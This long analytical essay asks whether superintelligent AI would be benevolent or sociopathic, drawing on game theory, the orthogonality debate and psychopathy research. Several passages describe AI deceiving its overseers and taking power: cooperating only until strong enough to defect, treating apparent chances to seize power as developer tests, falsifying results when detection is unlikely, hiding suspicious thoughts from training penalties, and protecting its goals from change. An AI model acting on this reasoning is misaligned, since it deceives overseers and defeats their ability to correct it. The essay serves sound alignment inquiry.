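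The number of rounds the stronger side must expect for cooperation to be worthwhile rises mostly at high values of P. It increases by one as P goes from 1 to 2, and by another 18 as P goes from 2 to 2.9. If the chance of another round is 0.9, cooperation remains worthwhile until P reaches about 2.8. An agent that cooperates only for gain may therefore behave well during most of its rise to power, so its partners could learn little from its record about what it will do at the end.

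Power could also increase the reward for a single betrayal. If T rose from 5 to 9 and P stayed at 1, cooperation would require a 0.75 chance of another round, up from 0.5.

Lincoln Cannon (2010) reports in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* that Fox used horses as an example in a lecture on the same subject. People had good reason to feed horses as long as they needed them for transport and farm work. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, although the animals were no less willing to work. Cannon objects that the growth of the animal rights movement suggests a more hopeful view. But people who campaign for horses mostly do so because they care about them, which is evidence that humans can value other creatures for their own sake, not that a horse's usefulness protects it.

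### Who gets included

Peter McCluskey points out in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* that even if cooperative agents come to dominate the world, they may not cooperate with humans. He finds good support for the idea that cooperators will dominate. Single cells joined to form animals, and societies that cooperate well have become richer and longer-lived. Evidence that concern for outsiders will keep growing is harder to interpret. We judge past changes by our present standards, so they would look like progress even if we had only been following fashions.

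McCluskey suggests looking at how people treat cats and chickens, neither of which can punish humans. Cats often live comfortably because many people happen to enjoy their company, while most chickens live on factory farms. He has the impression that growing human intelligence has not improved the treatment of such animals, but that growing wealth has, slightly.

Chickens are also extremely useful to people, which has made them one of the most numerous birds on Earth but hasn't given them good lives. A weaker party with something to offer may therefore survive on terrible terms. McCluskey also imagines a milder bad outcome, in which AI treats humans as zoo animals and keeps them safe at the expense of their happiness.

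### What might restrain a much stronger agent?

An agent may be stronger than its rivals without being sure of it. Suppose its best estimate of P is 3.5, so conflict looks better than cooperation. But it sees a 5% chance that the other side has a hidden weapon, in which case it would lose 20 per round in a conflict. Its expected payoff from conflict is then 0.95 × 3.5 − 0.05 × 20, or about 2.3, and cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 0.75. An AI might similarly suspect that an apparent opportunity to seize power is a test set by its developers.

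The agent has reason to hold back only while it remains uncertain enough. In the example, conflict becomes the better choice again once the agent puts the chance of a hidden weapon below about 2%, and a very intelligent agent should be good at investigating whether one exists.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) finds more durable reasons for restraint. He assumes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. In his first game, the ASI wants zinc that humans own, which it can buy or steal. If it steals, the humans can do nothing, or they can bear the cost of taking the zinc back and punishing the ASI. The ASI prefers theft without punishment to trade, and trade to theft with punishment. If punishing a theft would cost the humans less than accepting it, they will punish it. The ASI foresees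 this and buys the zinc.

Thompson then takes away the humans' power to punish and considers three other things that might hold the ASI back.

The first is competition. If there are several ASIs and people can move between them, an ASI that takes too much will drive people away and lose what they would have produced.

If there is only one ASI and nobody can escape, it still benefits when people produce more, as an autocrat benefits from a larger harvest. Suppose it can either take everything now, which yields 100 but leaves people unable to produce anything else, or take 40 every year, starting now. If it gives each year's income d times the weight of the year before, the yearly payments are worth 40/(1 − d). That is at least 100 when d is 0.6 or more, so a patient ruler would leave people enough to keep working.

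Finally, an ASI can't steal goods that don't exist yet. People could threaten to produce only what they need to survive, and the ASI might then do better by paying them in advance. Thompson takes this idea from an economic model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

He concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans can neither punish the ASI nor escape it, and that the ASI is short-sighted. But his arguments also assume that people produce something the ASI wants and could not get with fewer resources without them. If machines could produce the same goods with less land and energy, patience would make matters worse, because a patient ASI would give more weight to the land and energy it would save in the future by replacing people. Economists correctly point out that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with others, but this shows only that trade is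 better than no dealings, not that it is better than taking the other party's land.

Having several powerful agents may not protect a weaker party either, because they can cooperate with one another at its expense. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, European governments agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, with no African representatives present. The agreement reduced the risk of war between the Europeans but did not protect the people whose land they were claiming.

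### A lasting disposition to cooperate

If an agent cooperates only when it expects to gain, others will trust it only in situations where it wouldn't gain by cheating. A person known to be honest by nature can make deals that a calculating person can't. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions such as guilt help people make such deals, because these emotions are hard to fake and make a person worth trusting. A selfish agent might therefore have a reason to become truly good.

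The argument depends on how well others can detect a cheat. Suppose agents face the same payoffs as before but meet only once, and cooperate only with partners who seem honest. An honest agent whom everyone recognises earns 3. A cheat earns 5 from each partner it fools and 1 from each partner who detects it. If it fools half of them, it earns 3 on average, the same as the honest agent. Honest agents therefore earn more than cheats only if partners detect cheats more than half the time.

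People can often tell whether someone they know well is trustworthy. They would have much more trouble with a superintelligence, which could probably imitate any sign of good character they knew to look for. It might also make itself trustworthy only for as long as it needs partners. Advanced AIs might be able to make reliable promises to one another by inspecting each other's code, but that would not help humans who could not understand the code.

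The mathematician Olle Häggström describes a case in which an agent would permanently change its final goal under pressure (*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, 2021). The agent is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and reads its goal directly from its code. The captor threatens to destroy the paperclip maker, along with any paperclips the captor finds, unless it changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

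Under some theories of rational choice, the AI should refuse, because an agent that never gives in to threats is less likely to receive them. Even if it would agree, humans could use this method only if they were stronger than the AI and could read its goals. They are most likely to meet both conditions while they are still building the AI, when they could try to give it good goals directly.

### The argument from moral facts

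The third route leads to an agent that values others for their own sake. The most ambitious argument for it relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online essay, gives the argument in steps that amount to this:

1. There are true facts about morality.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs.
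3. They therefore tend to have more true beliefs about morality.
4. Believing that something is wrong gives an agent a strong reason and motive not to do it.
5. A superintelligence will therefore probably have final goals that fit its mostly true moral beliefs.
6. A superintelligence will therefore probably be moral.

Häggström calls a stricter version of these assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them.

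Philosophers dispute both realism and internalism, the view behind step 4. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would accept or lean towards both. The real share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

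General intelligence also might not lead to moral knowledge. Physicists can check a theory against measurements, but philosophers do not agree on what would count as checking a moral theory. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a superintelligence would have to understand mathematics, whose truths are not physical either, so there is no clear reason it should fail to understand morality. One reader responded that mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, and that an alien mind might start with different axioms about what matters. Two minds with different axioms could then disagree about morality even if both reasoned perfectly.

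For step 4, the same essay uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Most people think this man is irrational, although he makes no mistake about how to get what he wants. If he is irrational, then final goals can be irrational, and a superintelligence might see that making paperclips is not worth doing.

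This is a good counterexample to the view that no goal can be irrational. But the man does care about pain when Tuesday comes, so his preference conflicts with something else he wants. An agent that had only ever cared about paperclips would have no such conflict.

The essay also responds to the objection that some psychopaths are clever. It argues that psychopaths do care about their own suffering, but seeing that other people's suffering matters just as much may require a difficult argument that they have not understood or don't act on. The essay calls this last step controversial. Its author puts the chance that orthogonality is true at about 50%, which is reasonable for someone who finds realism very likely.

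Even if all the premises are true, they only describe tendencies. An AI might become able to overpower humanity long before it is wise enough to discover the moral truth. A moral superintelligence also might not be good for humans. Bostrom pointed out that if the correct morality demands as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might convert all matter, including people, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, he suggested reserving the Milky Way for humans and using the rest of the accessible universe to maximize pleasure.

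### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung argues that a superintelligence could know the moral truth and ignore it, even if it wrote better papers on ethics than any human. Moral reasoning is an ability, not a goal, and according to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is independent of final goals. If an AI's only final goal is to make paperclips, discovering that this is wrong gives it no reason, judged by that goal, to change it.

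In Dung's example, someone wants his football team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, so changing his goal would be a bad way to achieve it.

This reasoning assumes that an agent can be motivated only by what serves a goal it already has, and many internalists deny that. Dung therefore also argues against them from premises they accept. Even strong internalists, who allow no exceptions, accept that a professor of ethics might feel no motive to do what he teaches. They would say that he, like a psychopath, isn't making real moral judgements.

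The same would apply to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. Strong internalism implies only that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting". Weaker forms, which allow exceptions or stronger competing motives, offer even less reassurance.

Dung's answer is convincing against internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A critic could still say that understanding suffering in fact changes what a mind wants. That is a causal claim, so it needs evidence, and the evidence from psychopaths is too mixed to settle it even for humans.

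According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that a mind may learn to respond to a situation's moral and other features together, so that a developer could not easily remove the moral part without damaging general intelligence. Railton draws partly on psychopaths' cognitive deficits. But psychopathy and intelligence correlate at only about −0.07, so moral responsiveness and intelligence can't be closely connected in adult humans, though the connection might matter more while a mind is first learning.

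As evidence for his own view, Dung points to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure. Developers can choose almost any measure, and the system can become very good at maximising it. Some systems that learned to play video games scored points in ways that made no sense as play, such as moving in circles indefinitely, and getting better at scoring did not lead them to pursue a different goal.

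Dung admits that these are narrow tasks, and that nobody knows whether developers could train a system to handle the full range of real-world problems with whatever reward they chose. A system's reward also may not be its goal. Thompson explains that an AI may learn to pursue something else that happened to accompany high scores during training. Its goals would then be harder to predict, but not necessarily more moral.

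### Does intelligence include questioning one's goals?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), think that warnings about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill in finding means to a given goal. The claim that humans would lose control of a superintelligence is about general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

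Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. People who warn about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that it might win more often if it killed all humans. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. A program that can think about electricity supplies and human psychology is already reasoning about things outside the game, and they find it arbitrary to suppose that it would not go on to question its goal.

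They note that Fox and Shulman's model of intelligence, AIXI, does not allow for such questioning. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns about its environment and maximises a reward. The reward stays fixed however intelligent the agent becomes, so a conclusion about AIXI applies to other minds only if they resemble it in this respect.

Häggström replies that a superintelligence could think about its goals but would need some standard for comparing them. Suppose the paperclip maker wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its goal while deciding is still to make paperclips, so it would favor whichever choice produces more of them, which is usually to keep its current goal. For this reason, many researchers expect agents of very different kinds to protect their final goals from change.

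On his view, the Go program can consider whether killing everyone is bad in itself, and would conclude that it isn't. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is bad only if it makes the program win fewer games. Greater intelligence would only help the program avoid the mistake of believing that killing everyone is bad in itself, just as it would help it avoid believing that the moon is made of green cheese.

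Müller and Cannon's argument works only if there is a standard for goals that a reasoner can discover and that will then motivate it. Häggström thinks they are assuming moral realism without saying so. But his own reply assumes that the program's words for value refer to nothing beyond its goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip maker couldn't see that ecosystems are more valuable, Häggström answered that an AI that changed its mind for this reason would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

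The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that humans sometimes revise their goals after thinking about them. Dung gives two possible explanations. Our real final goals may be basic drives, such as hunger, which we don't revise. Or humans may differ from AI systems, whose goals may come from a training process separate from their reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a further explanation that does not require goals to stay fixed. On the companion site to If Anyone Builds It, they distinguish what an agent wants from what it wants to want. A bad-tempered father may want to shout at his children but also want to become more patient. If he learns to control himself, he changes in a direction he already favoured. They think an AI might also change its aims as it becomes smarter. But they expect its preferences about its own wants to be as strange as its other wants, so it would not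 come to resemble a maturing human.

This explains how reflection can make some people kinder without making every possible mind kinder. It rests on the premise that an AI's wishes about itself would be strange, but whether they would be depends on how the AI acquires them. An AI that wanted to become more compassionate might well use its intelligence to do so.

The argument for fixed goals is also weaker when a mind has many competing goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect real AIs to have. When two goals conflict, the agent has to give one of them less weight, and neither goal alone determines which. Lincoln Cannon makes a similar point against Fox. He notes that existing programs have competing goals, and doubts that a rigid mind would count as superintelligent. He may be right that reflection would change a mind with competing goals, but this argument doesn't show that the mind would be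 likely to become kind.

Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, considers that an agent's goal may shift as it reflects, until it reaches one it no longer wants to change. If orthogonality is right, almost any goal could be such an endpoint. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, there is only one. There could also be several, in which case an AI's initial goals would determine which one it reaches.

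### Feeling other people's pain

The philosopher David Pearce argues in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) that a callous mind is missing knowledge. He grants that some sociopaths have high IQs and know that their victims suffer, but he thinks IQ tests ignore the ability to represent what another mind feels. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. Pearce imagines a "full-spectrum" superintelligence with a far stronger form of this ability. It would feel every creature's pain as its own, so it could not casually hurt anyone.

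On this view, ordinary people have a milder version of the sociopath's defect. We each feel our own toothache more vividly than a stranger's and act as if it mattered more. Pearce regards this as a mistake about the world, which evolution favoured because it helped our ancestors survive.

His argument needs two disputed premises. The first is that understanding pain fully means feeling it. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can know what causes the pain, how bad patients say it is and how to stop it. She may lack some knowledge of what it feels like, but an AI could predict and manipulate people very well without that knowledge. The second is that feeling someone's pain makes an agent want to help. It may only make the agent want the feeling to stop. People upset by a beggar's misery sometimes cross the street to avoid him instead of giving him money.

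Gordon Worley, a reader of the essay, objected that humans understand others partly by using the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, and that a superintelligence might work differently. The blog's author answered that a mind without this kind of understanding might still take over the world, but would not be a full-spectrum superintelligence. This reply preserves Pearce's conclusion for full-spectrum minds, but gives no reason to expect the first very powerful AI to have such a mind.

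## What can a human sociopath tell us about an alien or artificial mind?

Nobody has met an alien or a superintelligence, so sociopaths are the nearest known example of a capable mind that doesn't care about others. Some people cite them as proof that a mind can be intelligent without caring about others. Others expect a clever machine to charm, lie and betray as sociopaths do. The proof works, but it establishes rather little. The prediction is much weaker, because sociopaths lack a conscience but keep most other human drives, and a machine may lack those too.

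### The sociopath as proof

One clever person who truly doesn't care about others is enough to refute the claim that intelligence makes every mind care about others. This is true however much that person differs from a machine, just as a penguin refutes the claim that all birds fly however little it resembles a parrot.

Someone who thinks intelligence leads to concern for others can reply that the concern appears only at a level of intelligence no human has reached. No human case could refute that claim, and none supports it. They can also reply that real psychopaths fail to understand something, a possibility that the experiments on empathy leave partly open.

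Clever sociopaths show that ability can exist without concern for others, but they don't show how often this happens. A machine might have both or only ability, and to say which is likely, we need to know how people build it and what they train it to want.

*Against Coercion* (2026) describes an imaginary "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps start to enjoy killing them. It then raises the question of why an AI that can rewrite itself wouldn't take the digital equivalent, deleting its moral sense to become more efficient. Most parents would refuse the pill even without a law against it, because they care about babies now and can see what would happen after they took it. An AI that wanted to protect people would have the same reason to refuse, but one that wanted something else and experienced its moral rules only as an obstacle would have a reason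 to delete them.

By the same reasoning, a machine that didn't care about people would usually have no reason to take a "conscience pill". So what an AI wants when it becomes able to change itself may matter a great deal.

### What a machine may lack besides a conscience

People who predict that an AI would behave like a sociopath usually argue from its lack of feelings. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) argues that any empathy an AI displays would be an imitation, like that of a psychopath who wins someone's trust and then exploits them without regret. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, in a passage quoted by Futurism, writes that without consciousness "we would necessarily be sociopaths". But sociopaths are conscious, so although they show that consciousness isn't enough to make someone kind, they can't show how a mind without it would behave.

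In humans, guilt and sympathy restrain other drives. A man who wants money, admiration or revenge may leave his neighbour alone because he would feel terrible about hurting him. Without that restraint, he becomes dangerous because he still has those drives. A pocket calculator also lacks guilt and sympathy, but it is harmless because it has no drives. The danger from a machine without a conscience therefore depends on what the machine is trying to do, and human sociopaths are poor evidence about that.

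A human sociopath's motives are mostly familiar. He may want status, so he takes credit for a colleague's work. He gets bored and takes risks for the thrill, which is one reason many psychopaths end up in prison. He may resent an insult for years. He also wants to stay alive and out of jail. An AI might have none of these motives, and might be more patient and harder to catch than he is.

An artificial mind could also do terrible harm without malice or selfishness. Suppose a system controls a dam, and its only goal is to generate as much electricity as possible. It fills the reservoir until the water covers a village. The system doesn't hate the villagers and gains nothing for itself, and it might wreck its own hardware if that produced more power. Real psychopaths aren't especially malicious either. Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* distinguishes them from the bloodthirsty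 sadists of popular cinema, who do evil for its own sake. Films may also be why some people expect a machine to be malicious.

A sociopath also has human limits. He has one body, needs sleep and depends on other people for food and money, whereas software can run as thousands of copies that work day and night. But developers can test and retrain software in ways that no psychiatrist can with a patient. They can put the same system through a situation a thousand times with one detail changed, and retrain it when it behaves badly.

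Fear of punishment is another difference. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the objection that penalties work on humans because they frustrate desires and cause fear and pain, which AI agents don't have. It replies that an agent needs only to be goal-directed for penalties to work. A fine, for example, would give an AI a reason to obey if it needed the money for its goal, whether or not it felt anything. This seems right, but the penalty has to affect the goal. Prison deters people because nearly everyone wants to be free, but there may be no penalty that works on nearly every machine.

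Upbringing matters too. Even a neglected child grows up among people who feed him, talk to him and punish him. Engineers may train a machine in a simulated world with no people in it, or on a vast amount of human writing. A system trained on human writing could learn to act like the many sociopaths described there, and the cause would be imitation rather than a missing conscience.

AE Studio's *How To Raise A Psychopath* tries applying Hare's checklist to language models, AI systems trained to predict text. It finds that impulsivity, shallow affect and superficial charm "all seem fairly apt", but acknowledges that a language model can't be promiscuous, fail at marriage or go to prison. Other items, such as lack of remorse, fit machines too easily, because even a spreadsheet would meet them. The checklist was designed for prisoners, and nobody knows what a high score would predict about software.

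*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls it "Artificial Mind Projection" when people attribute human-like minds to systems merely because they behave fluently. It also warns of the opposite error, "Artificial Mind Blindness", which is overlooking psychological organisation in a system because it differs from biological minds. A developer might make this error by reasoning that a program can't have a personality disorder and so can't be systematically deceptive.

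### Nerantzi's "amoral yet rational" agents

Many headlines compare AI to psychopaths, including Mind Matters' *All AI's Are Psychopaths* (2020), which complains that AI doesn't care why anything is so. The legal scholar Elina Nerantzi took this headline for the title of her paper *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (2025), in which she tries to work out what the comparison could mean. She argues that some AI agents and some psychopaths are both "amoral yet rational". They are amoral because they lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and rational because they can find effective ways to reach their goals.

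She means psychopaths who are callous and manipulative but not especially impulsive or violent, and who may do well in jobs such as finance. Her AI agents follow what the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call the standard approach, in which an agent is given a goal and chooses the action with the best expected outcome for it. Such an agent might blackmail its opponent to win at chess, or manipulate a market to make a profit. She compares both the psychopaths and the AI agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person of economic theory.

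Nerantzi concedes that the likeness isn't literal. AI agents aren't human, there is not enough evidence that they are conscious or can feel pleasure and pain, and they can't choose or reconsider their goals as people can. They also lack moral emotions for a different reason than psychopaths do. On her account, an AI can't feel guilt because it can't feel anything, whereas a psychopath can feel things and could in principle have felt guilt.

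Her main interest is law, where the comparison is useful even if machines don't behave like psychopaths. Courts hold psychopaths criminally responsible, but most legal scholars think an AI can't be. If lacking moral emotions is a good reason to excuse an AI, it is also a reason to excuse psychopaths. So if courts are right not to excuse psychopaths on this ground, it isn't enough to excuse an AI either, although an AI's inability to suffer might be.

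The comparison has problems as a forecast beyond those she concedes. She describes both kinds of agent as calculating their own interest, but an AI whose assigned goal is to raise money for a hospital isn't pursuing its own interest, even if it defrauds the donors. She also writes that psychopaths treat all wrongs as breaches of convention, but the adult patients in James Blair's 1995 experiment mostly made the opposite mistake and treated conventions as moral rules.

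One of her own examples suggests that people who lose their emotions don't become perfect calculators. The neurologist Antonio Damasio treated a businessman he called Elliot, who became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery. Elliot struggled with trivial decisions, took foolish risks and couldn't wait for a larger reward. People apparently need emotion to decide what matters. A chess program can choose a move without emotion because its designers have given it a way to score positions. So a person who has lost their emotions may make decisions quite differently from a machine that never had any.

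Other critics question whether AI is amoral in the same way. According to Briefly's *Are AIs Really Psychopaths?*, a summary of a Psychology Today article that discusses Nerantzi, developers could program a self-driving car to hit a telephone pole and kill its driver to save a group of children. The car would be following a moral rule without any moral feeling. The article warns that such systems may cause harm they don't foresee, because they don't grasp consequences as people do. A skilled manipulator, by contrast, usually understands very well what will happen to his victim.

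*Artificial Persons* (2026) cites the philosopher Jen Semler's argument that AI systems may possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons. If so, lacking emotions wouldn't make them amoral. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (2025), Semler still thinks humans should make certain decisions, because artificial moral agents would lack consciousness and so differ from humans in their feelings and moral status. Jeanette Kennett defended moral rationalism using the example of people who find it hard to empathise but are scrupulously fair. These people are some evidence that good conduct doesn't always need strong fellow feeling, but they have other feelings, so they can't show that a mind with none would behave well.

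### Can we extend the human trend upwards?

Optimists also argue that because more intelligent people commit fewer crimes, a superintelligence might commit fewer still. In an online exchange about superintelligence, one participant complained that people who expect AI to be dangerous have not engaged with the research on IQ and crime. Another objected that extrapolating from that research is like assuming a rocket a hundred times larger than the Saturn V will be safe because large rockets blow up less often than small ones.

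The first participant answered that large rockets are safer because companies spend more on testing them, and that no similar explanation accounts for clever people. He argued that if intelligence and goals are unrelated in machines, someone should explain why they seem to be related in humans.

Clever people may commit fewer crimes because they often have better legal ways to earn money, more to lose from a conviction and more foresight. Some of the correlation may also come from causes that affect both ability and behaviour. Lead poisoning in childhood, for example, can lower a child's IQ and may make him more impulsive. If so, protecting children from lead will make them both cleverer and better behaved, but adding processors to a computer won't improve its behaviour in the same way.

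An explanation that fits a pattern among humans may predict the opposite pattern outside the human range. Suppose a theft brings in 7 units, and people steal whenever their expected loss is smaller than that. Suppose also that abler people are less likely to get caught but have more to lose.

| Ability | Chance of getting caught | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Steals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ 85 | 50% | 10 | 5 | Yes |
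| IQ 100 | 40% | 20 | 8 | No |
| IQ 115 | 30% | 40 | 12 | No |
| IQ 130 | 20% | 65 | 13 | No |
| Far beyond any human | 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | Yes |

A researcher who studied only the four humans would correctly find that intelligence reduces theft. They would be wrong to extend this finding to the last row, because the humans were honest only while others had a reasonable chance of catching them. The example exaggerates, since real people also have consciences. But we can't learn from the human data how much of the trend would remain for a mind that police and courts could not restrain.

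Human minds also vary little compared with possible machines. Everyone who has taken an IQ test has a human brain, and most grew up in a family and went to school. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* points out that AI algorithms differ from one another much more than humans do. "AI" covers both language models and A*, an algorithm that finds the shortest route through a network. A trend among people doesn't apply to both merely because they are intelligent in some sense.

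So pessimists who extrapolate from sociopaths and optimists who extrapolate from clever, law-abiding people make similar mistakes. The pessimists assume that sociopaths behave as they do only because they lack a conscience, and the optimists assume that clever people obey the law only because they are intelligent, but both behaviors also depend on everything else that humans have in common.

### Would an alien be more like us?

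An intelligent alien that evolved might resemble humans more than an AI does, as Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 in a passage reposted in HotAir's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines*. Evolution would probably give the alien motives related to food, injury, disease, predators or offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free riders and care about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of this, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

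The reasons evolution favours cooperation don't seem peculiar to Earth. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread when

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely related they are. Costs and benefits are measured in expected offspring. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, so a gene that costs its carrier one offspring can spread if it gives a sibling more than two. Unrelated animals that meet repeatedly can also gain by exchanging favours, as players do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

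Cooperation has evolved many times. Ants and termites are not close relatives, but both live in large colonies where most members raise the offspring of others. Naked mole-rats, which are mammals, do something similar. Vampire bats share blood with hungry companions and are more likely to feed those that have fed them. This is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, and it is a reason to expect cooperation elsewhere too.

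The evidence is limited because all these animals come from one planet and inherit their traits in much the same way. Octopuses are intelligent but mostly live alone, so intelligence can evolve without much social life. But a species capable of contacting us, for example by building a radio telescope, would probably need many individuals to share knowledge and work together. We should therefore be more confident that its members cooperate with one another than that intelligent aliens in general do.

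Cooperating with one another doesn't mean being kind to outsiders. Ants attack neighbouring colonies, and groups of chimpanzees sometimes kill members of other groups. An alien species that reproduced by cloning would have a relatedness (r) of 1, so its members might readily die for each other but never develop the feelings that humans use in dealing with strangers. Calling such an alien a sociopath would be misleading, because a human sociopath lacks concern that is normal in his species, while an alien indifferent to humans might be unusually kind by the standards of its own species.

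Bostrom also argued that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human values, because a program can easily count digits of pi but can hardly measure human flourishing. Language models have weakened this contrast, because they pick up human ideas about flourishing from human writing without anyone having to define it in code. In that respect a language model may be more like us than any alien. But knowing what people value is different from valuing it, and developers still have to ensure that a system uses this knowledge as they intend.

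### Byrnes's case for a ruthless machine

Steven Byrnes gives a better reason than any human case for expecting a machine to act like a sociopath. His argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* concerns how an AI finds actions that work, and goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI that could found successful companies or invent new sciences would not be choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones.
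2. In practice there are two possible explanations. It searches for actions that will bring about what it wants, or it imitates people who already know what to do.
3. An AI that searches is ruthless by default, because such algorithms look for whatever maximises an objective, by any available means.
4. An AI that imitates isn't ruthless by default, because the humans it copies mostly aren't. Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability this way.
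5. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so it can't produce superintelligence.
6. Superintelligence will therefore depend on search, and will be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

Byrnes calls the search route "consequentialism", meaning that the AI chooses actions for their results. Suppose an AI is asked to raise a company's score in a customer survey. Repairing faulty products would bring the score to 80, and falsifying the survey would bring it to 100. An AI that imitates human managers will usually repair the products if 97 out of 100 managers would, but an AI that searches for the highest score will falsify the survey.

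The company then subtracts 50 points whenever it detects falsification. If it detects 60% of cases, falsifying earns 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 70 on average, so the AI repairs the products. If it detects only 20%, falsifying earns 90, so the AI falsifies again. The AI is honest only while the chance of detection is above 40%, so a penalty that works on a weak system may fail on one better at hiding what it does. Byrnes says such algorithms turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

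This AI feels no contempt for the customers. It resembles a sociopath only in that it weighs honesty against gain, but that may be what matters for the people it deceives. Byrnes objects to such systems for some purposes, but is happy for them to play chess or design chips.

To explain why imitation isn't enough, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans have invented science and industry since the Stone Age without anyone giving them the answers, but he doubts that language models could do the same. To make progress, they would need to tell good new ideas from bad ones, which he thinks would have to involve checking ideas against results. He also thinks the influence of the human writing they started from would fade as they learned more.

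### Objections to Byrnes

Commenters on the post asked how Byrnes knows there are only two routes to superintelligence. One suggested that language models might think at length and then train on their own best work, or that programmers could combine many models in a larger program. Byrnes replied that errors would accumulate in the first case, and that models would struggle with whole new fields of knowledge in the second. He also said that if another plausible route existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. This argument is weak evidence about a technology nobody has built yet.

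Developers can also mix the two routes. One commenter noted that they now rely increasingly on reinforcement learning after training a model to imitate human text. Such a model might search hard for ways to achieve goals it acquired from people. Byrnes's argument would then depend on whether the imitation or the search had more influence, and he thinks the search would have more in any system that went far beyond human knowledge.

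Humans are the most obvious counterexample. We search for ways to get what we want, and have invented writing and nuclear power, but most of us aren't sociopaths. Byrnes answers that evolution gave humans social instincts, which make us care about friends and want to fit in, and that nobody yet knows how to give a machine similar instincts. He thinks a solution probably exists and is trying to find one. But he acknowledges that making a kind human may require a human body, a human community and years of growing up at human speed, which would be impractical for an AI.

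He concedes that an AI can search for results without being ruthless, provided it wants the right things. Another commenter added that an AI's plans aim at whatever its internal evaluation rewards, which could in principle be loyalty or keeping promises. But the commenter also cautioned that a powerful search might find plans that score highly on the AI's measure of loyalty without being loyal.

In one long exchange, a commenter and Byrnes debated whether training would favour sociopaths. The commenter argued that if he pretended to care about his friends while exploiting them, they would notice and he would end up with fewer close friends. He added that human evolution mostly produced people who care, and that AI developers have better ways to detect pretence, since they can record everything a system does and study its internal workings. Byrnes replied that a sufficiently clever sociopath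 can copy anything a caring person does whenever that is useful. He thinks people find deception tiring mainly for emotional reasons that need not apply to a machine. He also fears that if developers penalise a system for suspicious thoughts, it will learn to hide them.

However, if a ruthless AI can copy everything a caring one does, it will earn the same rewards in training. Byrnes acknowledges that training pressure might at best be neutral, but he expects it to favour the schemer. If it were neutral, much would depend on what the system was like at the start, and one that began by imitating people might already have fairly decent habits.

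Another commenter hoped to preserve those habits through character training, which trains a model to fit a description of good character. He thought it more than 50% likely that this would keep advanced AIs nice, though he was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes doubts the effect would last. He argues that the method works because people in human writing who promise to be honest usually are, and that it would stop working as a model moved further from that writing. Neither could cite a system that had gone through this kind of open-ended learning, and Byrnes doubts that language models ever could.

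One commenter asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if AI systems stayed non-psychopathic even when reinforcement learning dominated their training. Byrnes said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company skipped imitation entirely, trained a system only by reinforcement learning and the system wasn't psychopathic. He would probably feel confused if a language model stayed non-psychopathic after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. He said he might still find an explanation without giving up his view. Good behaviour from a model that still relies heavily on imitation wouldn't count against his view, because his argument predicts it.

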